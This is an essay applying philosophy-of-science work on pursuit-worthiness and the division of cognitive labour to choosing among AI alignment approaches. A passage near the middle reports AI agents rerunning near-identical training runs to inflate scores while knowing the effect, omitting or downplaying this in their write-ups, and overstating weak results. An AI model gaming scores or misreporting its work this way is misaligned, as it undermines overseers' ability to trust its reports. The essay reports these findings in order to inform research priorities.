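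The same fact can be evidence against a theory and a reason to work on it. In 1980 almost nobody was studying the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. This neglect was some evidence against the idea, since other researchers had presumably judged it unlikely, but it also meant that Marshall and Warren could contribute a lot by working on it. Explanatory weaknesses can also attract researchers, as Lichtenstein points out, because each one gives a theory's supporters a definite problem to solve. Tycho Brahe, who believed that the Sun moves around the Earth, disliked the complicated devices that astronomers used to explain why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. He tried to eliminate these devices using methods borrowed from the Copernicans. His research was fruitful, but it did not save the Earth-centred theory.

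Fleisher counts neglect as a reason to pursue a theory only if the theory is still a live option, so neglect alone, like weaknesses alone, does not recommend a theory. Marshall and Warren's theory was a live option because researchers had observed bacteria from stomachs, and the study that seemed to rule the theory out had not used the silver stain that could have revealed them. Believers in a flat earth have no comparable reply to the evidence against them. In a later paper, *Intellectual Courage and Inquisitive Reasons*, Fleisher uses the idea to explain how someone who takes serious risks for an improbable theory can be courageous rather than reckless.

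Some things that would help inquiry are also the wrong kind of reason for choosing a theory. Fleisher imagines a scientist, Sammy, who gets slightly more done on days when she has a good sandwich. She must choose between two theories, and the laboratory working on theory A is near her favourite sandwich shop. Working on A would therefore help inquiry a little, but the shop does not seem to be a scientific reason for choosing A. Fleisher explains this by the limits of human judgement. People who tried to consider every small influence on their work would never reach a decision, and people who considered only a few would probably give them too much weight. Scientists do better with an unwritten rule that excludes all such influences.

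Fischer notices that this explanation depends on the effect being small. If one laboratory had food and the other had none, the difference in output might be large enough to matter. It would still be odd to call theory A more promising, since closing the canteen would not make the theory less interesting. Fischer therefore distinguishes the promise of a theory from the promise of the setting where people work on it.

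A laboratory with a lot of computing power can make faster progress on almost any approach to alignment, which is a good reason for a researcher to work there. But the computing power is a reason to prefer the laboratory's approach only if that approach would make better use of it than rival approaches would.

### Is there an experiment worth running?

Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, argues that philosophers have paid too much attention to theories. A theory's promise depends partly on whether there are worthwhile experiments to do on it, and the theory's own merits don't determine whether there are. For example, physicists know that the Standard Model must fail at extremely high energies, because it leaves out gravity. But reaching those energies with current technology would require a collider about ten million kilometres in size, as Fischer notes in *Scientific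 Promise*.

Less extreme limits also affect what scientists pursue. A collider that reaches much higher energies is probably decades away. King argues that physicists are therefore right to work on models that existing machines can test, or that take a radically new approach, even when those models lack the simplicity and generality physicists used to look for.

Fischer gives three reasons to assess the worth of an experiment separately from the worth of the question it addresses. There is usually more than one way to investigate a question, one facility can serve several questions, and a successful experiment can raise questions that nobody had asked.

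*Scientific Promise* helps fill the gap in Whitt's account with a list of experimental virtues. A good experiment produces a clear signal against background noise and gives precise results that require few doubtful assumptions to interpret. Sensitivity to many different conditions also helps, especially when researchers are exploring without a definite hypothesis. In 1967, astronomers who were not looking for pulsars, which emit regular pulses of radiation, discovered them because their radio telescope had unusually fast recorders.

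The best experiments are worthwhile whatever the result. Before the Large Hadron Collider ran, physicists had strong arguments that it would find either the Higgs boson or some other new phenomenon, because without either, their calculations would violate a basic principle of quantum mechanics. Fischer calls this a no-lose situation. Many tests of AI systems lack this guarantee. Researchers learn something when a system fails a test of honesty, but a system that passes may be honest or may have recognised the test.

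### Questions to ask about an alignment approach

Anyone can turn these indices into questions about an alignment approach without first deciding whether the approach is correct.

| Question | Can researchers answer it now? |
|---|---|
| Have its concepts become more precise, or gained from ideas in other fields? | Yes, if it has a record |
| Have people extended it to new problems without a special fix for each? | Yes, for problems with present systems |
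| If it relies on an analogy, how precisely do the two sides match? | Partly, because one side may involve future systems |
| Do its assumptions have any support besides one another? | Usually |
| Do its known problems leave researchers something definite to do next? | Yes |
| Is there an experiment that would teach them something whatever the result? | Yes, for present systems |
| Will its methods work on systems much more capable than the people overseeing them? | No |

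Researchers can answer most of these questions now because they are mainly about whether there is useful work to do. But several of the answers hold only for present systems, so an approach that does well on all of those questions could still fail later.

The question about experiments needs particular care when an approach depends on a new instrument. In the 1970s the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves. When others could not repeat the result, he replied that they had not done the experiment properly. Nobody had an independent way to know what a working detector should show, so the two sides could not easily settle whether the waves were absent or the detectors were faulty. One remedy Fischer describes is to calibrate an instrument on something scientists already understand. Alignment researchers can do this with present systems by planting a fault in a model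 and asking a team that does not know about the fault to find it. They cannot yet do this with a fault that only a much more capable system would have.

They also cannot list all the ways such a system might go wrong. Fischer calls this modal uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which results are possible, and recommends experiments sensitive to a wide range of results as a partial remedy. An approach is more promising on this count if its tests can detect failures its supporters don't already expect.

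The last question in the table matters little for approaches that aim to find faults in the models companies use today. But the promise of an approach that aims to oversee systems nobody has built depends heavily on the answer, and for now researchers can only test whether its methods keep working as the available models become more capable.

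## How should promise be weighed against cost and the chance of being right?

An approach that looks promising may well fail, so researchers still have to decide whether further work on it is worth the cost. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce treated such decisions as a problem in economics. Hypotheses reach scientists "in an overwhelming flood", he wrote, and testing even one of them uses time, energy and money that could have produced other ideas. He wanted scientists to practise an economy of research, choosing what to test by comparing what they can expect to learn with what it will cost. He claimed that no other serious consideration bears on the choice, though some of his modern followers don't go that far.

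### Expected gain minus cost

Fischer writes Peirce's idea as a formula:

PW(R) = EEG(R) − C(R)

R is a research project and PW(R) is its pursuit-worthiness. EEG(R) is its expected epistemic gain, the value of what researchers might learn from it, weighted by the probability of each outcome. C(R) is its cost, including researchers' effort, money and equipment. A project is worth pursuing in the absolute sense if its PW(R) is above zero, and more worth pursuing than another if its PW(R) is higher.

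Nyrup calculates the expected gain from the ways a project can end. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, write this out for a hypothesis that researchers may eventually accept, reject or leave undecided:

EEG = Pr(accept) × V(accept) + Pr(reject) × V(reject) + Pr(undecided) × V(undecided)

Pr is the probability of each ending if researchers pursue the hypothesis, and V is the value of that ending.

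Suppose approach X has a 0.6 chance of working, would bring a gain of 10 if it did, and costs 3. Approach Y has only a 0.1 chance of working, but would bring a gain of 100 if it did, and costs 4. This example ignores, for now, anything researchers might learn from failure.

X: 0.6 × 10 − 3 = 3

Y: 0.1 × 100 − 4 = 6

Y is the better bet, although it will probably fail. It remains better than X until its chance of working falls below 0.07, and it is worth pursuing in the absolute sense until that chance falls to 0.04. A funder who supported only approaches more likely than not to work would choose X and give up half the expected value.

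Evidence that an approach is correct still matters because it changes the weights. If new results raised X's chance from 0.6 to 0.9, X would equal Y, and if X were certain to work, it would come out ahead, 7 to 6. But an approach does not need a minimum chance of being correct to be considered. After studying the fifth force and other cases, Franklin similarly concluded that physicists weigh how plausible a hypothesis is against how interesting it is and how easily they can test it.

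Entry conditions may still make sense for reasons other than evidence. Fischer discusses a proposal by Marina DiMarco and Kareem Khalifa, who think that some features of a research question oblige capable scientists to work on it, while others, such as needless suffering for laboratory animals, forbid it. But stronger considerations can override even these rules. Fischer prefers the economic approach because most projects have both merits and drawbacks that somebody has to weigh.

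Y scores higher only because its claimed gain is so large, which should make people suspicious of such claims. If its supporters claimed a gain of 10,000, a chance of one in a thousand would produce the same score. Claims like that are easy to make in alignment, where many researchers think the stakes are enormous. But if X and Y would solve the same problem equally well, success is worth the same in both cases, so at equal cost the likelier approach is better. The less likely approach deserves priority only if it would achieve something the likelier one would not, or if it costs less.

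### What failure is worth

So far the example assigns no value to Y failing, though that is the most likely result. Peirce thought that scientists could rarely expect a hypothesis to be entirely satisfactory, so they should consider beforehand "what will happen when the hypothesis breaks down". He compared research to twenty questions, in which the best questions narrow the field as much as possible whatever the answer. A scientist may likewise test a hypothesis just to get it out of the way. Peirce also saw an advantage in testing simple hypotheses, because it is easier to see how the results differ from a simple hypothesis's predictions, and so to think of a better hypothesis.

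Suppose that showing Y to be a dead end is worth 5, because other researchers can then stop working on it, and that an inconclusive result is worth nothing. A team could study Y in either of these ways:

| | Quick study | Thorough study |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of showing that Y works | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of showing that Y fails | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Chance of no clear answer | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Expected gain | 11.5 | 14 |
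| Cost | 4 | 5 |
| Score | 7.5 | 9 |

The thorough study scores higher because it would usually settle the question, which is worth the extra cost, even though it is no more likely to vindicate Y. For the same reason, if two approaches are equally likely to succeed, one whose failures are easy to recognise is a better candidate for early work than one whose supporters can always blame the experiment.

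The cost can also depend on how the project ends, as Curtis-Trudel and colleagues point out. A single undetected lie would refute a method that is supposed to detect every lie a model tells, whereas confirming the method would take a long series of tests. If confirming it costs 13, refuting it costs 3, and it has a 0.1 chance of working, the expected cost is 0.1 × 13 + 0.9 × 3 = 4. Its supporters may cite the cost of complete success, but the field would usually spend much less.

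Researchers can also accept an approach that doesn't work. Nyrup's general model allows for this by letting the value of accepting an approach depend on whether it actually works. Suppose that a team studying Y has a 0.1 chance of concluding that it works, but half of such conclusions would be wrong, and a wrong one does as much harm as a right one does good. Leaving aside the value of rejecting Y, the score is then 0.05 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 − 4 = −4, and Y is no longer worth pursuing.

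Most of that harm would come from relying on Y. If nobody relies on it until better tests exist, most of the harm drops out of the calculation, and pursuing Y becomes reasonable again. So before a field puts much effort into an improbable approach, it needs evidence that its tests are sound more than evidence that the approach is sound.

### Theoretical virtues as benefits and costs

Nobody knows how to measure the quantities in these examples for a real project. Duerr and Fischer propose estimating them from theoretical virtues, the qualities that scientists value in a theory. To judge the benefits, an evaluator asks how likely further work is to produce a theory that fits the evidence, explains a lot, connects separate phenomena or leads to new discoveries. Work on a model can also benefit scientists indirectly, by improving their techniques, even if the model describes the world poorly.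 Physicists study the Ising model, for example, though they know its picture of a magnet is too simple to be true.

On this account, the costs are the mental efforts of an idealised scientist. A theory takes less effort to work with if it is simple, or if it resembles one scientists already understand, because they can reuse its methods. Duerr and Fischer give the standard model of cosmology as an example of a theory that scientists pursue mainly for such practical reasons, since it fits a wide range of data with only six or seven adjustable numbers. They also count opportunity costs, meaning the benefits that neglected ideas might have brought. Some virtues bear on both benefits and costs. For example, a theory that suggests next steps may lead further and is also easier to work on.

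Curtis-Trudel and colleagues call it an oversight to leave out time, money and physical resources. Their objection is especially strong in alignment, where an experiment on a large model may take little thought but a great deal of computing power. Duerr and Fischer present their account as an idealisation, and a funder could add these resources to it. Counting mental effort also needs care, because it favours what the field already knows. An approach that nobody has worked on will seem to require a lot of effort partly because it is unfamiliar.

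Duerr and Fischer expect an evaluator to decide how much each virtue matters, compare that ranking with theories she already regards as outstanding successes and with her general views about science, and adjust all three until they fit together. They do not expect her to add up the virtues. She must know the science and be impartial, but two competent evaluators may still reach different verdicts. Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr agreed that quantum mechanics made accurate predictions, but only Einstein thought it fitted badly with the rest of physics.

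Duerr and Fischer hope that such disagreements will usually be limited, because most evaluators will choose similar examples of success, such as relativity or Bohr's model of the atom. Alignment researchers have no comparable set of agreed successes, so there is less reason to expect their rankings to converge. The account is still useful for questioning particular judgements. For example, if someone recommends an approach for its simplicity, a critic can ask whether simplicity makes success more likely or only makes the work cheaper.

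### What nobody can calculate

Subtracting costs from gains requires measuring both in the same unit, and nobody has a way to do that for computing time and an explanation of how a network represents a lie. It also requires a complete list of possible outcomes, with a probability for each. Fischer doubts that scientists can meet these requirements, especially in foundational research.

Jamie Shaw takes a more radical view of research that serves no urgent practical need. He argues that since nobody can predict which of these projects will succeed, we can treat all the proposals as equally promising and choose between them as a matter of taste. He cites studies that compared reviewers' scores with measures of later success, such as citations. The scores had some predictive value over periods of less than five years but none over longer ones.

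Fischer replies that foundational research has timelines of its own, and that success is hard to predict when research does not respond to a well-defined need. A team responding to such a need can plan the work in stages and evaluate each one, whereas foundational projects often change direction in response to findings. By this standard, a project to make models report their mistakes more often is fairly easy to assess, while one on what it would mean for a model to have goals is much harder. The second project should not score low for that reason, because a funder who supports only projects with reliable estimates will neglect foundational work even when its value is high.

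Funders can compare some projects without numbers. If two projects have the same expected gain, the cheaper one is better, and if they cost the same, the one with the higher expected gain is better. Nyrup has used this reasoning to explain the appeal of analogies, which let scientists study a new subject with fewer resources by applying a modelling strategy they already understand. In harder cases, it can help to find the probability at which the decision would change. In the example, funders only need to know that Y's chance of working is above 0.07 to prefer it to X. They can agree on Y if their estimates range from 0.1 to 0.4, but if the estimates range from 0.01 to 0.2, they still have to settle whether Y's chance is above 0.07.

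### When AI agents make research cheap

AI agents are now lowering the cost of some kinds of research. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is also falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents complete 46 per cent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, but heavy use can still be expensive, with some researchers' agents costing as much as $23,000 a day.

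A fall in cost can change which ideas are most worth pursuing even if the evidence for them stays the same. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues imagine a hundred hypotheses that all cost the same to pursue, of which the first has the highest expected gain. With invented numbers, the first might have an expected gain of 10 and the others 6 each, at a cost of 5 each. Subtracting cost from gain leaves 5 for the first and 1 for each of the others. If a new method then cuts the cost of every hypothesis except the first to 0.5, each of the others is left with 5.5, which is more than the first.

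Something like this happened in biology with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It can do in seconds what may take weeks or months in a laboratory, and its database holds more than 214 million predictions.

AI agents are unlikely to make all alignment research cheaper at the same rate, because they do best when a computer can score their attempts automatically. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), they have already beaten human experts at using weaker models to train stronger ones, a common stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Approaches with automatic scores will therefore rank higher against approaches whose main problems are conceptual. Their lower cost is a legitimate reason to prefer them, but it isn't evidence that they are right.

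Curtis-Trudel and colleagues warn of "illusions of pursuitworthiness", in which AI leads scientists to think an idea is more worth pursuing than it is. An idea may look more plausible than it should, as when AlphaFold confidently predicts a stable shape for part of a protein that has none. It may also look more fertile than it is. For this they cite a 2025 experiment by Si and colleagues, in which expert researchers carried out ideas for work on language processing. The ideas from language models turned out worse than those from human experts.

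They call the remaining danger an efficiency trap. Scientists may pursue poor ideas because they are easy to pursue, or make choices that save effort now but require more later. Some structural biologists worry that good predictions of protein shapes will draw attention away from how proteins fold, leaving the field with weaker theories. Alignment researchers could fall into a similar trap if they kept improving scores on honesty tests while hardly anyone studied whether the tests measure honesty.

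The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project, from having the idea to showing that it worked. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a new method of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training. It compared their work with a recent method, invented by people and unseen by either model, in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes.

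OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, after adjusting for how much its own method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their records show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing and Sol's left them out, so people had to check everything.

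Newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, did better but still fell short. One, Fable 5.1, tried to implement the method, which was known to work, but gave up after several experiments produced negative results. The test covered only one method, and Owen and Bye stress how fast agents are improving. Still, it shows that a negative result from a cheap experiment can be as misleading as a positive one.

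Kirgis and colleagues found related weaknesses when they gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 for each. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers firmly rejected both results. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and presented negative results from small datasets as substantial findings. When reviews criticised the research design, the agents added caveats and carried on. These are failures of judgement about what to pursue and when to stop.

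The cost of a project therefore has to include checking what the agents report. If checking adds 3 to the cost of each lower-cost hypothesis in the earlier example, its score drops from 5.5 to 2.5, and the first hypothesis is the best choice again. Agents will help most with approaches whose results are easy to check.

Lower research costs also make it more worthwhile to try approaches that are unlikely to work. If Y cost 0.4 instead of 4, it would be worth trying even if its chance of working were just over 0.004. But suppose a field tries a thousand such approaches and four of them work. If its tests pass every approach that works and one in a hundred of those that don't, about fourteen will pass, and ten of those won't work. A field that tries many improbable approaches therefore needs stricter tests before relying on any of them than a field that tries a few likely ones.

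## Does being the most promising approach justify taking most of the field's effort?

The calculations in the last section treated each approach as a single project with one cost and one chance of success. To divide researchers among approaches, people also need to know how much each extra researcher would add. The hundredth person on the best approach may add almost nothing, while the first person on its rival adds a good deal. An approach can therefore deserve only slightly more than half of the researchers even if it comes first in every ranking.

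Kitcher (1990) introduces the problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* with an imaginary day in the history of chemistry. On the morning of 23 April 1787, the evidence favours the phlogiston theory over Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49. At noon Lavoisier performs an experiment that reverses the figures. If every chemist follows the evidence, the whole profession abandons phlogiston as soon as the news arrives. None of them has made a mistake, but someone in charge of the profession would have wanted chemists working on both theories, before and after noon.

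Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it solves only part of this problem. The chemists can agree that both theories deserve work, whichever one they believe, and still not know how many of them should work on each.

### How many researchers should the favourite get?

Kitcher answers this question with a hypothetical case in which chemists want to know the structure of a molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess and build models. They all agree that crystallography is more likely to work, so they all use it. They never find the structure, because only model-building would have revealed it.

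In the simpler of Kitcher's two models, the chance that an approach succeeds with n researchers is

P(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the approach's chance of success if it had unlimited researchers, k measures how quickly it responds to extra people, and e is about 2.718. With k = 0.05, each new researcher closes about 5 per cent of the remaining gap between the present chance of success and p. Kitcher assumes that the two approaches cannot both work, so the field's chance of success is the sum of their separate chances. For a field of N researchers, the best number to put on the favourite is

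n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

where p₁ belongs to the favourite, p₂ to the rival, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a field has 100 researchers, a favourite with p₁ = 0.6 and a rival with p₂ = 0.3. If k is 0.05, the formula gives (5 + 0.69) / 0.1, or about 57 people on the favourite and 43 on the rival. If k is 0.005, it gives a number above 100, so everyone should work on the favourite. The table shows the field's chance of success for several ways of dividing the researchers.

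| Favourite–rival | k = 0.05 | k = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 100–0 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 90–10 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| 80–20 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 57–43 | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| 50–50 | 0.83 | 0.20 |

When k is 0.05, extra researchers soon have little useful work left to do on the favourite. The first 14 should all join it, but the fifteenth adds more by starting on the rival, and from then on the two should grow at the same rate. If 99 people were working on the favourite and none on the rival, the rival's first researcher would add about seventy times as much as the favourite's hundredth.

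When k is 0.005, a field of a hundred people should put everyone on the favourite. The hundredth person there still raises the chance of success by 0.0018, while the first person on the rival would raise it by 0.0015. The field would need 139 people before anyone should work on the rival. So concentration is best when a field is small relative to its problem.

In this model, the best split gives the favourite a fixed number of extra researchers, and that lead becomes a smaller share of the field as the field grows. With k = 0.05 and 1,000 researchers, the best split is 507 to 493, even though the favourite is twice as promising. AI agents that did much of the research would act like extra researchers, so they would strengthen the case for dividing the field.

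Nobody knows the value of k for an alignment approach, but the table still gives some guidance. Moving the first ten people to the rival raises the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.71 if k is 0.05, and lowers it by less than half a percentage point if k is 0.005. So being the most promising approach may well justify taking most of the field's effort, but rarely all of it.

### Critical mass and shared tools

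The first model assumes that the earliest researchers on an approach add the most. Kitcher also considered approaches on which a few people achieve very little, progress speeds up once there are enough of them, and it slows again as the approach fills up. If M is the number of people an approach needs to reach its full prospects, and x is n/M, its chance of success is

P(n) = p(3x² − 2x³)

until n reaches M, and p after that.

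If each approach needs 30 people (M = 30), a field of 100 can fully staff both, and any split that puts at least 30 people on each has a 0.9 chance of success. If M is 200, the field cannot fully staff even one. Putting everyone on the more promising approach then gives a 0.30 chance of success, while an even split gives only 0.14 because each team is too small to get far.

The reason for concentrating in that last case has little to do with the favourite's merits. If both approaches had prospects of 0.45, putting everyone on either one would give a chance of about 0.23, while dividing the field equally would still give 0.14. The researchers could therefore choose an approach by coin toss and all work on it. They would need evidence that the problem requires a large team, but not that the approach they chose was better.

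An approach can need a minimum number of researchers because of the tools they share. Interpretability researchers, for example, need software for recording a network's activity and people to maintain it, and a group of three might spend most of its time on that. But this is a reason to concentrate on one approach only if the tools are specific to it. A collection of models with deliberately planted faults can serve both interpretability and oversight researchers, so the work of building it is no reason to put everyone on one approach.

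Adding people to an approach can also hinder it. The philosopher Stephen Stich pointed out to Kitcher that if a method involves watching sensitive animals, a crowd of observers will disturb the behaviour they are studying. In alignment, a hundred researchers might similarly have to compete for the same few hours on a large model.

### Approaches that fail together

Kitcher's assumption that two approaches cannot both work makes the strongest case for dividing a field, because the rival then works only where the favourite does not. Kitcher says that dropping the assumption complicates the algebra without changing the general conclusions. That holds if the two approaches succeed or fail independently, but not if the rival depends on the favourite's assumptions. For the same 100 researchers, with k = 0.05, the results are:

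| How the approaches are related | Best split | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| At most one can work | 57–43 | 0.83 |
| They work or fail independently | 63–37 | 0.68 |
| The rival can work only if the favourite can | 100–0 | 0.60 |

Two alignment methods could be related in the last of these ways if both assumed that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answers. One might look for signs of deception in the reasoning, and the other might train a second model to criticise it. If the reasoning turned out to be misleading, both methods would fail. Working on both may still be useful for other reasons, but it doesn't protect the field if their shared assumption is false.

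An unlikely approach can be a better hedge than a likelier one if its assumptions differ from the favourite's. If the rival has prospects of only 0.1 but works in cases where the favourite cannot, the best split of effort is about 68 to 32, and the field's chance of success rises from 0.60 to 0.66. A rival with prospects of 0.3 adds nothing if it succeeds only in cases where the favourite would have worked too. Assessments of how concentrated a field is should therefore count assumptions as well as methods, since ten teams with ten methods may all depend on the same assumption.

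Kitcher also assumes that everyone can tell whether an answer is correct. Alignment researchers often can't, which gives them another reason to pursue more than one approach. Two methods that rest on different assumptions can check each other, as when an oversight method catches sabotage by a model that an interpretability tool had cleared. Kitcher's calculation doesn't include this benefit, which exists even if the first method works well enough.

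### How likely must a theory be before everyone should work on it?

The models so far concern methods. Kitcher has another for rival theories, in which evidence of correctness matters more directly. Exactly one of two theories is true, and q₁ and q₂ are their probabilities. If everyone works on the first theory, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If the community divides, it gains a smaller amount, u₂, provided that the true theory overcomes its problems and so settles the dispute, which has probability p. Dividing is better when

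p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

With u₁ = 10, u₂ = 8 and p = 0.5, the left side is 4, so the community should concentrate only if the favoured theory is more than 70 per cent likely to be true. If divided work had a 0.9 chance of settling the dispute, the threshold would rise to 86 per cent. The more likely divided work is to show which theory is true, the more evidence a community should want before it concentrates on one.

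These thresholds fall well short of proof, and they depend heavily on the penalty for being wrong. Kitcher says that a community that has all worked on the false theory has wasted its effort, yet the model subtracts as much for this as it adds for complete success. If wasted effort counted as zero, concentrating on the favourite would be worth at least 5 and dividing only 4, so the community should concentrate however evenly the evidence was balanced. A large penalty makes sense if the community would then rely on the false theory, for instance by releasing AI systems that depend on it.

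### Who would work on the rival?

Researchers who each choose the approach most likely to succeed will all choose the same one, even when the best split is 57 to 43. Kitcher's solution is to suppose that they care only about winning a prize, and that everyone working on the successful approach has an equal chance of getting it. A crowded approach then becomes less attractive, because each person working on it has a smaller chance of winning.

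In the example with k = 0.05, researchers stop switching when 72 are on the favourite and 28 on the rival, because each then has about a 0.8 per cent chance of the prize and nobody would gain by moving. The field's chance of success is 0.81, close to the best possible 0.83 and far above the 0.60 that the high-minded researchers achieve.

Ambition works less well when approaches need a critical mass. If M is 30 and everyone is on the favourite, one person who switches to the rival will achieve almost nothing, so everyone stays and the field's chance of success remains at 0.60. But a group of eight would gain by switching together, and others would then have reason to follow until about 33 had moved and the chance had risen to 0.9. Kitcher concludes that a community can benefit from laboratory directors who take their staff with them when they change their minds. A few large AI companies can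 move people in groups, but this helps only if they don't all move in the same direction.

Under science's priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets all the credit, however close others came. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens explains the rule as a way of dividing resources among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. The rule suits problems where a second success adds little, such as finding a molecule's structure. It suits alignment less well, because a second method of detecting deception would be a valuable check on the first, but the rule would not reward whoever developed it.

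Incentives like these work well only if researchers know roughly how promising each approach is and how many people are working on it. Kitcher defends this assumption as an idealisation of ordinary judgements, such as the sense that an approach is overcrowded. But the models may be sensitive to their assumptions. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, an account of his research, Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models and found qualitatively different behaviour. They concluded that the models do not show that the priority rule produces the best division of labour.

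In *Feyerabend's well-ordered science* (2018), Jamie Shaw argues that his doubts about predicting success apply to these models too. A funder in 1910 who wanted to support work on what we now call climate change would have had no reason to pay for studies of blackbody radiation, the radiation an ideal hot object gives off. Those studies looked like physics for its own sake, but they turned out to matter for understanding the greenhouse effect. Shaw outlines a system that would distribute funding by lottery instead.

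A lottery is a reasonable response to complete ignorance if the first few researchers on an approach can make progress quickly. In Kitcher's simpler model, an equal split is best when approaches have equal prospects, and a lottery would produce something close to one. But if each approach needed 200 people, a lottery would spread a small field across projects too small to succeed. So even a funder who can't predict which approach will work has to judge how large a team each one needs. Team size is often easier to judge than success, because it depends on the work to be done in the next few years.

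### Agreeing too soon

In Kitcher's model, researchers know each approach's prospects from the start. Kevin Zollman studied what happens when researchers have to learn those prospects by doing the work. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes Zollman's simulations and reruns them with different settings.

In the version Zollman published in 2010, each simulated scientist starts with random opinions about how well two methods work. In every round, each scientist makes 1,000 attempts with the method they currently think is better. They then revise their opinions based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. One method succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the other 50.1 per cent. After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checked whether everyone had settled on the better method.

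The groups had up to ten members, and Zollman varied who saw whose results. In a ring, each scientist sees the results of two neighbours, while in a complete network each sees everyone's results. Groups in complete networks agreed sooner, but they were more likely to agree on the worse method.

This happens because such a small difference is easy to miss. A method that works 50.1 per cent of the time will succeed in fewer than half of 1,000 trials about 46 per cent of the time. In a complete network, everyone sees the same unlucky results and may drop the better method together. Nobody then uses it, so no new results arrive to correct the mistake. In a ring, only a few people see the unlucky results at first, and the others keep testing the method.

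Zollman found that stubbornness can have the same benefit. Scientists who start with strong opinions keep testing their preferred method through a bad run, even if they see everyone's results. But when the scientists were both stubborn and poorly connected, many groups had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for the community to find the better method and then ends.

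Rosenstock and colleagues ran at least 10,000 simulations for each setting and found that poor communication is an advantage in only a small part of the range of settings. In groups of ten, the advantage fell below two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and vanished at 52.5 per cent. At a 52.5 per cent success rate, only about 5 per cent of batches of 1,000 trials make the better method look worse than chance. Larger groups also make fewer mistakes. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, complete networks found the better method in 99.12 per cent of runs and rings found it in all of them. But complete networks took 20 rounds on average, while rings took 1,977.

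The danger is therefore greatest when a field has few researchers, little data, and approaches that are hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues doubt that anyone can say which real communities meet these conditions. Alignment seems to meet at least the last two conditions for questions about future systems, since researchers can test their methods only on present ones.

In the simulations, the two methods succeed 50 and 50.1 per cent of the time, so choosing the worse one hardly matters, and the result is less alarming than it sounds. The choice could matter much more in alignment, because two approaches might perform almost equally well on today's models and very differently on much more capable ones. Early results would then give researchers little help in choosing between them.

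Even then, hiding results from one another would be an odd way to deal with a shortage of data. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer to have some scientists keep investigating both theories, and to set standards for how much data a community needs before it settles on one. Zollman's later work with Erich Kummerfeld supports the first suggestion. In their simulations, each scientist sometimes tries the method that looks worse. Rings performed better when scientists did this rarely, but complete networks performed better when they did it often. Alignment researchers could likewise share everything they learn, provided some of them keep testing approaches that currently look worse.

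Other models give similar results. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, represent a research topic as a landscape that scientists explore without a map. Followers learn from what others have done, while mavericks avoid what has already been tried. Mavericks make the followers more productive, so a mixture of the two is ideal in many fields. Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, extended this model and found that diversity helps only when the problem is difficult enough. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many things help groups find good solutions by keeping several solutions under consideration for a while. One example is people's reluctance to change their habits.

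None of this justifies dividing researchers among approaches permanently. In all these models the aim is to find a good approach. Once the evidence is clear, people who keep working on a bad one are wasting their time, but it is hard to know when the evidence is clear enough.

### Should a field starve a failing programme?

Philosophers argued about this difficulty long before anyone simulated it. Lakatos, in *Methodology of scientific research programmes*, proposed judging whole series of theories instead of single ones. He called such a series a research programme. It has a hard core of assumptions that its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of others that they adjust when something goes wrong. A programme is progressive while its new versions predict new facts and some of those predictions succeed, and degenerating if its supporters only adjust it afterwards to fit facts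 that other people have discovered.

Lakatos gives the example of William Prout's 1815 hypothesis that the atoms of every element are built from hydrogen. If so, atomic weights should be whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight is about 35.5, and for most of a century Prout's supporters had to blame impure samples or poor measurements. Then physicists discovered that chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights of about 35 and 37. Prout's idea had been much closer to the truth than its record suggested.

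Cases like this led Paul Feyerabend to object, in an essay for Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, that scientists get no guidance from Lakatos's standards. If a degenerating programme can recover, it may be reasonable to stay with it. Without a time limit, the standards rule nothing out, but any limit would be arbitrary because the programme might recover a year later.

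Lakatos accepted that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, so long as they admit how badly it is doing and how risky their choice is. But he thought that journals could refuse to publish their papers and foundations could refuse to fund them. Scientists would remain free to pursue the programme, but the community could withdraw its support. A programme without money or journals is much less likely to recover, because it stops producing results that might change anyone's mind, as happens to an abandoned method in Zollman's simulations.

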